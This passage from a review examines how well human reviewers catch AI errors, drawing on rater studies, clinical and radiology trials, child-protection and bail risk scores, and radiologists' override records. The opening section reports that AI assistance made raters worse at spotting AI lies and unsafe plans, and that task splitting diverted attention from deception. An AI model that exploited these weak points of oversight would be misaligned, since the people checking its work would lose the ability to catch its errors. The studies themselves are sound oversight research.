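### When help spreads the AI's mistakes

The previous section's estimates of opportunity and ceiling came from AI safety questions used by Shi and colleagues, who also studied what happens when people get AI help. In all, they collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters, on questions such as whether an AI was lying in a conversation. They again took the most common answer among three or more people as a panel's answer. Without help, the panels were slightly less accurate than Claude Sonnet.

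Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help for raters. The first showed them up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without Sonnet's confidence. The researchers hoped that seeing alternatives would help raters recognise when the favoured answer was wrong. In the second, Google's Gemini split the question into subtasks, completed those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater.

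| Panel accuracy (per cent) | Without help | With candidate answers from Sonnet | Without help | With subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 36.7 | 20.6 | 36.2 | 21.8 |
| Questions the AI got right | 76 | 84 | 78 | 89 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the panels became much worse on the questions the AI got wrong. With Sonnet's candidate answers, the share of all questions on which the panel could have corrected the AI fell from 12.7 to about 7.1 per cent. The highest accuracy a perfect router could reach therefore fell from 78.0 to about 72.4 per cent.

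On detailed plans that were unsafe, panels were right 89.7 per cent of the time without help, 81.2 per cent with candidate answers and 84.9 per cent with subtasks. With help, they became more accurate on safe plans, which means they approved more plans of both kinds. This is worrying for safety checks, because the extra unsafe approvals outweigh the gain on safe plans if an unsafe plan does much more harm than a needless refusal.

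Showing raters alternative answers did not have the effect Shi and colleagues had hoped for. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who chose a listed candidate picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time on lie detection and 16 per cent of the time on questions about which reply a person had preferred. Guessing at random among three candidates would have given 33 per cent. Raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they were not simply following its ranking. Perhaps Sonnet's top candidate came with the most convincing rationale, or the wrong answers it ranked first were also the ones that appealed to people.

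With the subtask method, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks on questions about cultural knowledge. In 86.5 per cent of sessions, it left none for the rater to answer, so most raters were reviewing the AI's work rather than adding their own.

Choosing between the human and AI answers afterwards did not recover the loss. Raters who had help with subtasks were more confident, so a router that compared human and AI confidence chose their answers more often. The combined answers were 0.5 percentage points less accurate than those using unassisted raters, a difference that could be due to chance.

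Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the help caused the changes. They ran the conditions as separate online studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that participants were randomly assigned. Some groups were also very small, with only 11 people judging plans without help, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted conditions.

The assistants also could not search the web on two sets of factual questions, while the AI systems used for comparison could. On one of these sets, candidate answers reduced the panels' accuracy by 26.3 percentage points, so part of the overall loss may come from poorly informed help. On questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

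Data problems can also easily distort studies like this. Before Shi and colleagues cleaned their data, older ratings had given the unassisted panels on one dataset about seven votes per question, while the assisted panels had about three. The larger panels were more accurate, which reversed the apparent effect of the help. On another dataset, the software that read the answers had silently dropped about a quarter of the unassisted responses because of their formatting.

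### Physicians and a failing AI

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, that tested whether physicians would notice an AI getting worse. The 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Only six of them (12.5 per cent) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and 37.5 per cent said so when the researchers asked directly.

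The physicians were less accurate than the AI even when it was working well. When it was 90 per cent reliable, they scored 81 per cent, so they must have answered wrongly in at least a tenth of the cases it got right. When the AI was always wrong, their accuracy of 58 per cent was also the share of its errors they caught. If there were only two possible answers, that is not much better than the 50 per cent they would have got by ignoring the AI and guessing.

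The last stage was also hard because the researchers had deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw, so a physician who stopped trusting the AI still had to make sense of conflicting evidence. Recognising that a system has failed is a different skill from knowing the right diagnosis. In a hospital, a physician who could only recognise the failure could still report the system and get it switched off, but the trial suggests that few would do so unprompted.

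Neely cautions that the trial covered only one diagnostic skill, that 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and that the AI's failure was far more abrupt than most real ones. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice, but physicians who used the same system every day would have more chances to notice it.

### Radiologists who underuse good advice

People can also give an AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays on an interface like the one they normally use. The radiologists sometimes saw only the image and sometimes also saw the AI's probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

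The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who were confident less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two mistakes in how radiologists combined evidence. One is automation neglect, giving the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information. Unlike algorithm aversion as defined earlier, this can happen without having seen the AI make a mistake. The other is treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though it and the radiologist's own judgment draw on the same X-ray.

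An invented example shows how the mistakes interact. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia, and the X-ray raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. The AI's reading also favours pneumonia by 3 to 1. If the two readings were independent, the odds would multiply to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. But if both rest on the same shadow in the image, the AI adds nothing, and the probability stays at 75 per cent. A radiologist who wrongly treats the AI as independent, but gives it half the weight an independent reading deserves, multiplies the odds by √3 instead of 3. The result is about 5.2 to 1, or 84 per cent, which is too confident even though the radiologist discounted the AI.

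In Agarwal and colleagues' model, AI help can be harmful when people treat overlapping evidence as independent, but never because of automation neglect alone, since using part of a good signal is better than using none. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore not fully solve the problem, and in the example above it would make the estimate worse.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds automation neglect in an experiment where the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability. Participants kept giving weight to their first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate than people.

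Clinical history, unlike the AI's predictions, improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reason for the scan, none of which the AI used. This is good evidence that people can benefit from facts a system lacks. The radiologists had more trouble combining what they knew with the AI's predictions.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI help. Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and Topol of Scripps Research have since argued that radiologists and AI should have separate roles (RSNA, *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*).

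Like other deferral rules, the rule that assigns these cases to the AI or to a person cannot use information the AI doesn't have. It may therefore assign a patient to the AI alone even when the patient's clinical history contains a crucial fact that the AI lacks.

### Who is checking

Averages also hide differences between reviewers. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* is based on part of the radiology data and covers 140 of the participants. In the main design, 107 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each of the four conditions. Medical Xpress' *Does AI help or hurt human radiologists' performance?* (2024) says the effect "depends on the doctor" and that researchers do not yet fully understand why.

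Police often have a person review the matches that facial-recognition software suggests, and people vary greatly in how well they recognise faces. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared human judgments of facial similarity with those of six systems. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), nearly 4,000 people took a standard face-recognition test, and those with higher scores tended to agree more with the algorithms. Agreement sometimes also depended on whether the faces were Black or white, and this effect differed between systems.

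Dobolyi sensibly concludes that organisations should measure how good a reviewer is at the task, as they would for an AI model. But the study measured how often people agreed with the software, not how many false matches they caught. A police force that chose strong face recognisers as reviewers could expect them to agree with the software more often. That could be because the reviewers and the software are both usually right, or partly because both rate the same wrong faces as similar. The force would have to test its reviewers on known false matches to find out which.

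Reviewers' beliefs about where an output came from can also matter. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, using a list of which of the pupil's five answers were correct. In one version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. In the other, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

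Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. Their own marks were on average 1.6 points from the fair mark when they thought an AI had given the harsh one, and 1.4 points when they thought a colleague had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, this distance was 22 per cent larger with the AI label. For the lenient mark, the averages were 1.8 points for an AI and 1.9 for a colleague, which is not a significant difference. People may therefore defer to an AI on only some kinds of error, which a single catch rate for all errors can fail to show.

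More strikingly, the teachers did poorly under either label. The suggested mark was three points from the fair mark, and the teachers' own marks were still off by at least about half that much, even though the list made the fair mark easy to work out. Changing the label from "AI" to "colleague" would remove only a small part of that error.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh AI mark stand because they saw its source as competent and responsible. This explanation is shaky because the teachers rated the source after giving their own mark, and they rated human graders as more able than the AI in both versions. The difference between the labels was clearest among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, though Goulas and colleagues advise caution about comparing these groups. Confidence with technology, at least, did not seem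 to protect teachers from the AI's mistakes.

### Explanations and forced first judgments

A common proposal is to have the AI explain its answer so that the reviewer can spot a flaw. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected performance. In their 2026 analysis, however, they found that people gained more from AI when it explained itself. They call this finding exploratory because studies that used explanations may also have differed in other ways.

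The gain was also relative to people working alone, so it could have come from explanations persuading people to accept correct answers rather than helping them catch errors. Shi and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong. In the Shi study, raters saw a rationale beside every candidate answer and did worse on the questions Sonnet got wrong.

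Another proposal is cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves, usually by requiring them to form a view before they see the AI's answer. This is meant to protect their judgment from the AI's influence. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in its favour. But Neely reports that forming a view first did not improve performance in the heart-sound trial. In the last stage, when the AI was always wrong, physicians who had formed a view first scored 52 per cent, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65 per cent.

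This result has several possible explanations. The physicians formed their first view from sounds and images that conflicted, which may have made that view unreliable. A physician whose first view was wrong might also have taken the AI's agreement as confirmation, much like the radiologists who treated the AI as independent evidence. The difference may also be partly chance, since an even split of 48 physicians would leave only 24 in each group. Organisations can't assume that forming a view first works, though this result doesn't show that it generally makes people worse.

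In one design of the radiology experiment, radiologists diagnosed patients without the AI before diagnosing them with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality, though they used this design to check their other results, not to test a remedy. A person who forms a view first still has to decide how to weigh it against the AI's, which the radiologists found difficult.

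Giving people evidence without the AI's verdict looks more promising. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues (2026) in which raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the AI's conclusion. This gives the reviewer something to check, but it can help only if the decisive fact is somewhere the AI can search. If nobody had recorded Professor Glotz's broken leg, for example, the search would not find it.

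Organisations can also assign the person and the AI the parts of the work that each does better. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review had assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone was too uncertain to rely on (*g* = 0.22, 95 per cent interval −0.42 to 0.87). By 2026, there was more evidence that some division of labour is associated with better results, compared with both people alone and the better of the two, though this evidence was also exploratory.

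Dividing a check into poorly chosen subtasks can defeat its purpose. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work by Xu and colleagues (2026) in which subtasks helped people with factual questions but failed completely to help them detect deception. The subtasks had directed people's attention to the topic of a conversation and away from whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

### Limits of laboratory evidence

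Experiments need many more errors than a good AI makes. If the AI were wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a radiologist reading 60 X-rays would on average see fewer than one error, and researchers would need about 10,000 readings to observe 100 errors. So researchers often choose hard tasks or plant mistakes. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that AI often got wrong. Every mark in the teacher experiment was wrong, and by the end of the heart-sound trial the AI was always wrong.

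Frequent errors in laboratory experiments probably make reviewers look better at catching them than they would be with a good system, because people who keep seeing mistakes have more reason to look for them. The same experience could also make them reject more correct outputs. Catch rates and harmful override rates from a laboratory are therefore weak evidence of how the same people would perform at work, where they might see hundreds of good outputs before a bad one. Most experiments are also too short to show how a year of such work affects a reviewer's skill.

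The stakes are also low. Shi and colleagues paid raters $15 for a session of about an hour, and Goulas and colleagues gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists incentives, but the patients' care did not depend on the answers. A doctor whose mistake could harm a patient might look more carefully, or might follow the AI because that is easier to defend afterwards. We cannot tell from laboratory results alone which effect would be larger.

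The biggest gap for edge cases is that most of these experiments put everything relevant on the screen, so they don't test how reviewers use facts that only they have. Even in the radiology experiment, the radiologists received the clinical history, so they didn't have to realise that something was missing, phone the treating doctor or examine the patient. Laboratory results can therefore understate what a well-placed reviewer adds, and they can't show how often reviewers in real jobs look for facts that aren't on the screen.

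Some of the Greek teachers pointed this out in their comments, writing that a fair grade can depend on a pupil's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances, or on lessons missed because a teacher was away. The exercise they marked wasn't from a pupil they knew. If a teacher had known the pupil and raised the mark for one of these reasons, the experiment's scoring would have counted the higher mark as an error.

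## Randomised trials in hospitals, courts and child protection

In a field trial, professionals decide real cases and can use information beyond what is on the screen, such as a phone call, a police statement or a colleague's memory. Researchers randomly choose which cases come with AI advice, so any later difference between the two groups is due to the advice or chance. Most laboratory experiments have neither real stakes nor outside information.

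Randomised trials can test whether AI helps people, by comparing people who have its advice with people who don't, or whether people help AI, by comparing people who have its advice with the AI deciding alone. As in laboratory studies, only the second comparison tests the human check. Suppose doctors are right in 70 per cent of cases, an AI in 90 per cent, and doctors with the AI in 80 per cent. A trial without an AI-only group would show that the AI raised the doctors' accuracy by ten percentage points, but not that letting them overrule the AI lowered accuracy by ten.

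The second comparison is easy to overlook. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) sorts research on risk scores in criminal courts by whether it examines how well a score predicts, whether the score predicts better than a judge, or how the score changes judges' decisions. For the last of these, it compares judges with and without the score, which leaves out whether the judge improves on the score. It also notes that there is little evidence on when judges' overrides make decisions better or worse.

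### A risk score in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a risk score in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. A team has only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator, and sends one for about 30 per cent of reports. For randomly chosen households, the team could also consult the score. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. A household kept its original assignment if someone reported it again.

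The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the chance that the authorities will place the child in foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, 14 per cent at 15 and 48 per cent at 20. Developers trained the model on about 500,000 past records, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection. It does not use the new allegation, so the workers always had information that the score did not reflect. They knew this, and they could already look up nearly everything the model did use. Workers did not have to consult the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

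Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each report. When teams had the score, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 per cent, from 0.166 to about 0.132 per child. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Teams investigated about the same share of reports with and without the score, so the benefit did not come from visiting more families.

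The evidence for this benefit is good but not overwhelming. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time for injuries and about 5 per cent of the time for the index. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes was significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers chose the six measures before the trial but did not decide in advance how to combine them.

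Safeguards are meant to prevent rare disasters, but this makes the estimated average improvement depend heavily on what happened in a few families. When teams had the score, about 0.6 per cent of children were in the worst 1 per cent of the whole sample, compared with 1.5 per cent when teams did not have it. The difference is about 20 children. Everyone in that worst group was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average level of harm, so moving 20 children from there to the average would account for almost half of the overall improvement.

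### Why a score can help people who don't follow it

The chance of an investigation barely rose with the score, whether or not the team had it. But teams with the score seem to have chosen better which children to investigate. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score, though this difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, so the difference suggests that investigators were visiting more of the children in danger. When teams had the score, investigators also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent when teams did not have it.

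Grimon and Mills think the score let the teams focus on information it did not contain. Family records can be long and disorganised, and a team that spends its few minutes searching them has less time to think about the call. With the history summarised in a single number, the team can concentrate on what the caller saw, who has custody and whether anything has changed. Workers may also have considered how much another visit would help, which the score does not measure. Thirty per cent of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year.

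The teams' notes offer some support for this explanation. Teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". However, the researchers chose these groups of words with their explanation in mind, and some of the words refer to family history, which the score already covered. The researchers also cannot rule out that the score worked partly as a reminder to think about a family's history, whatever number it showed. Seeing a number does seem to have mattered, because when the score was temporarily unavailable to teams that should have had it, outcomes resembled those of the comparison group.

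Nearly all of the benefit came from complex reports. The harm index fell by about 0.10 standard deviations for reports where the team's notes contained a sign of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark, and did not change for the others. The pattern was similar for discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes, and stronger for children with a recent hospital visit of a kind linked to maltreatment.

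This suggests that people can use AI advice well when a case is hard, which is encouraging for edge cases. But 52 per cent of the reports had a sign of uncertainty, so these cases were hard but not rare. When teams did not have the score, children in complex reports also suffered more harm than children in other reports, so there was more harm to prevent.

### What would the score have done alone?

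The trial shows that the score helped people, but it had no group in which the score decided alone, mainly because the law would not allow that. Under state law, the agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history and a low score. It cannot investigate if the reported behaviour does not legally count as abuse or neglect, even if the child has a high score.

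Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened. They took the children whose teams had no score, ranked them by the score they would have had, and supposed that the agency would investigate the top 30 per cent. They then filled in each child's outcome as follows:

| | Score alone would investigate | Score alone would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Harm as recorded | Harm as recorded, assuming the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
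| Workers did not investigate | Recorded harm minus a hypothetical benefit from a visit | Harm as recorded |

The assumption in the top right cell favours the score, because it treats every visit the score would have cancelled as useless. In the bottom left cell, nobody knows how much a visit would have helped, so the researchers tried a range of values. If a visit reduces harm by less than one standard deviation, children did better with workers who had the score than they would have under the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. With larger benefits, the two approaches did about equally well. A benefit that large seems unlikely, because even the children placed in foster care during the trial had only about half a standard deviation more harm than the others.

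This estimate deserves some weight because the score does not outperform people even when given a generous allowance. But the estimate assumes that a visit helps every child equally, apart from those who had little harm to reduce. More importantly, it compares people who have heard the allegation with a model that never receives it. It is evidence that people can add something to a deliberately limited tool, but not that they would improve a model that also processed the call.

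The researchers also ran a check that needs fewer assumptions, on children who had the highest score, 20, but whom teams had decided not to investigate. These children later had almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average when teams could not see the score, but only about 0.1 more when they could, though a change this large could arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Teams that saw the highest score and still decided against an investigation therefore seem to have had good reasons. A rule requiring an investigation at that score might have helped teams working without the score, but it would have added little once they had it.

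The workers also weighed the intrusion of an investigation against its benefits. The researchers estimated that using the score alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did, and found no sign that this would have reduced harm more for those groups.

### A judge and a pretrial risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides shortly after an arrest whether to release the person on a "signature bond" (a promise to return to court) or require cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which the judge also received the Public Safety Assessment in some cases. This tool uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.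 Court staff gave the judge the assessment if the case number was even, so the assignment of cases was effectively random.

The judge had information that the tool lacked, including a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every file and sometimes the defence lawyer's description of the person's job and family. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the assessment and 705 of 948 cases with it. Imai and colleagues concluded that the assessment had little overall effect on decisions or on people's later behaviour. However, Grimon and Mills point out that the study evaluated only one judge, and that another might have followed the recommendations more closely or ignored them.

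*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up using nearly the same data, compared the judge alone, the judge with the assessment, and the assessment alone. This comparison is difficult because when a judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

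Randomisation solves the problem when comparing the judge's decisions with and without the assessment, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit a new crime on a signature bond. In the preliminary data, 22.4 per cent of people in the group without the assessment got a signature bond and then committed a new crime, compared with 21.3 per cent in the group with it. If that difference were real, then in every hundred cases the judge with the assessment would have set bail for about one more person who would have committed a new crime on a signature bond. The change in unnecessary bail can be calculated in the same way, from the share of people in each group who got a signature bond and committed no new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions.

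Researchers can partly estimate how the assessment alone would have performed from the cases in which it disagreed with the judge. When the judge did not see the assessment, the judge's decision differed from its recommendation in 284 of 943 cases. In 195 of them, the assessment recommended cash bail but the judge chose a signature bond, so court records show how the person behaved. In the other 89, the judge set cash bail where the assessment recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated a range of possible results for the assessment. Across that whole range, following the assessment alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did.

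In this trial, the judge made better decisions than the tool would have made alone, but using the tool did not improve the judge's decisions. Showing that human review improves on an AI's decisions is therefore not enough to justify keeping the AI.

The tool's poor result partly reflects its harshness. In cases where the judge did not see its recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail 36 per cent of the time, while the judge set it 25 per cent of the time. Only about 5 per cent of people in the study committed a new violent crime, so if that is the outcome to prevent, almost every cash bail counts as an error and the harsher decision-maker will tend to look worse. The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of error is considered to be. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if unnecessary bail was counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release. At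 lower values the result was unclear, and the tool was not clearly better at any value that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried.

They also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide the same cases. It too recommended far more unnecessary bail than the judge did. But it received only the tool's inputs, not the police officer's account, so the result is weak evidence about how a newer model would do with the whole file.

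These comparisons used interim data. The final results, covering hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, are in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024). The assessment did move decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, for example, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the assessment was available, compared with 58 per cent when it was not. But the trial found no significant change in new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

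The two likely reasons, according to Griffin and colleagues, are that the assessment did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well and that bail itself rarely changed what people did. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of people would misbehave on one kind of release but not on the other. If so, even perfect advice could hardly have reduced crime, and crime rates cannot show whether the court used the advice well. On courts more broadly, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Observational studies of judges' overrides cover many more judges than this trial.

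### One reader or two

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether an AI's risk score could be used to choose which mammograms need both. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. This is a milder form of deferral, because the AI determines how much human attention a case gets but a person still sees every case. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more the AI marked suspicious areas on the image.

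According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Their reading workload was 44.2 per cent lower, and false positives did not increase significantly.

The risk of this arrangement is that the AI gives a cancer a low score and the only radiologist who sees the image misses it too. If the cancer is then found before the next screening, it is called an "interval cancer". *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for almost 106,000 women, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group.

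This difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial does not establish that the AI reduced interval cancers. It aimed to show that the rate was at most 20 per cent higher with AI, and it narrowly succeeded, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent lower rate to an 18 per cent higher one. The results are good evidence that the hospitals could save almost half the reading work without missing many more cancers.

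Screening found 80.5 per cent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other group, where the total includes cancers that appeared after screening. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer got a negative result. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have appeared before the next screening. Some may have been caught a round early, while others might never have caused harm.

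MASAI is one of the few large trials of allocating human attention by risk, and it measured the errors that such a rule could hide. But the AI group had only about 80 interval cancers, too few to show whether screening with AI does worse on some rare type of tumour. The trial also cannot separate the effect of changing which scans get a second reader from the effect of the marks on the images.

### The missing AI-only group

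MASAI compared two arrangements that both relied on radiologists, so it does not show how much the radiologists added to the AI. Most of the results in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis of generative AI also do not show how much people added to the AI.

ScreenTrustCAD, another mammography trial covered in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, did measure how the AI performed alone. It was a paired trial, which means researchers compared different ways of reading the same women's mammograms instead of assigning women to different groups. This let them work out what the AI would have found alone without leaving any woman's care to it. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist and the AI found 4 per cent more cancers, and the AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. Neither was worse than two radiologists by the trial's standard.

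Together, these figures suggest that adding a radiologist to the AI raised the number of cancers found by about 6 per cent. This comes closer to testing the human check than anything in MASAI. It is still only half of the answer, because any second reader will tend to find more cancers and raise more false alarms. A hospital would need both figures to decide whether the radiologist's time was well spent.

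Paired trials suit mammography because a tumour is there whoever reads the image. In child protection, an investigation may prevent the injury that would have shown it was needed, and in court, cash bail may prevent a crime. Researchers then cannot simply compare the AI's answer with what happened later. Unless the AI decides some cases alone, they have to estimate a range for how well it would do, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did. The range is narrow when people and the AI mostly agree, and wide when they often disagree in cases where researchers cannot see what would have happened without the human decision.

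## Records of human overrides in deployed systems

Organisations that use AI often record what the system recommended and what the person decided. These records can cover more cases than most trials, and they come from ordinary work, where the system is usually right. Overrides are easy to find in the records, but it is harder to tell whether they were correct. Researchers have dealt with this by asking experts to rule on disagreements, by studying a software fault that made some outputs wrong, and by comparing many decision-makers who saw similar cases.

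### Lung clots at Northwell Health

Goldberg-Stein and colleagues (2026, *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*) examined 32,501 scans from Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York. Doctors order these scans to look for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Software from the company Aidoc marked possible clots, and a radiologist who could see its output wrote the report. When the radiologist and the software disagreed, specialist chest radiologists decided which was right.

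Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that the radiologist and the AI agreed on 97.8 per cent of scans. In 88.7 per cent of the disagreements, the experts sided with the radiologist. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers of scans:

| Disagreement | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot, radiologist rejected it | 155 | 26 |
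| AI found no clot, radiologist diagnosed one | 483 | 55 |

Nearly nine in ten of these overrides corrected a mistake, well above the half needed to break even. If the hospitals had always used the AI's answer, there would have been about 638 errors on these scans instead of 81.

Most of the benefit came from clots that the AI missed. Of the 3,226 scans with a confirmed clot, radiologists alone found the clot in 483 and the AI alone found it in 26. Agreement fell in the edge cases, to 58.6 per cent for clots in the smallest vessels and 60.1 per cent for chronic (long-standing) clots. Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes the software as marking sites of acute (recent) clots, so chronic ones were at the margin of its intended use. In both kinds of edge case, the radiologists needed no information beyond the scan, and they were apparently better than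 the software at reading unusual images.

The study provides much less evidence on how many of the AI's errors radiologists let through. Iversen quotes Goldberg-Stein as saying that radiologists with the AI's output detected 99.2 per cent of clots, which is 3,200 of the 3,226 known clots. But the adjudicators reviewed only disagreements, so the total leaves out any clot that both the radiologist and the AI missed. If there were another 100 of those, the true figure would be 96.2 per cent. The study also cannot give a catch rate, because an error by the AI came to light only if the radiologist had disagreed with it, so the radiologists would appear to have caught every one.

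The radiologists had also seen the AI's output before they wrote their reports. A radiologist who overlooked a clot but added it to the report after noticing the AI's mark would count as agreeing. So would one who saw a faint clot and dismissed it because the AI had found nothing. A count of disagreements therefore misses both the AI's help in the first case and its harm in the second.

*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared an approved AI's readings of scans from 3,316 patients with the reports radiologists had already written. The radiologists missed 60 clots and raised nine false alarms, while the AI missed 23 and raised two. The AI was therefore right in 69 of 94 disagreements, or 73 per cent, compared with 11 per cent at Northwell. The hospitals and patients were different, and the software may have been too. But part of the gap is probably because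 radiologists who can see a correct mark usually accept it, so many disagreements in which the AI would have been right never occur. The 88.7 per cent therefore does not show that Northwell's radiologists were better than the AI at reading scans unaided.

Adjudication is not perfectly stable either. Carey reports on an earlier version of the analysis, presented in December 2024, in which the AI was right in 23 per cent of disagreements across the same 32,501 scans. The number of disagreements was almost the same, so either the experts' rulings or the researchers' reading of the original reports must have changed. Radiologists were right much more often than the AI in both versions. However, the number of real clots that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had rejected, which is the most worrying figure in the study for patients, fell from about 94 to 26.

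### Fewer rejected flags over time

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a similar tool over five years of use. Their data covered 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists at eight sites of an academic health system. Slightly under half of the scans dated from before the AI was introduced. When the AI flagged a clot, the scan moved to the top of the radiologist's queue with a bright orange alert and a picture of the suspicious area.

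In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30 per cent of these flags. By the second year the rate had fallen to about 12 per cent, and it then roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2 to 3 per cent of the scans where the AI had found nothing.

The radiologists may have learned from the outcomes of patients with flagged scans that the flags were usually right, and so stopped rejecting correct ones. Or automation bias may have grown, and they stopped examining the flags critically. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think the data fit either explanation. They add that hospitals' incentives could have had the same effect, since a radiologist who rejects a correct flag may face a lawsuit over a missed clot.

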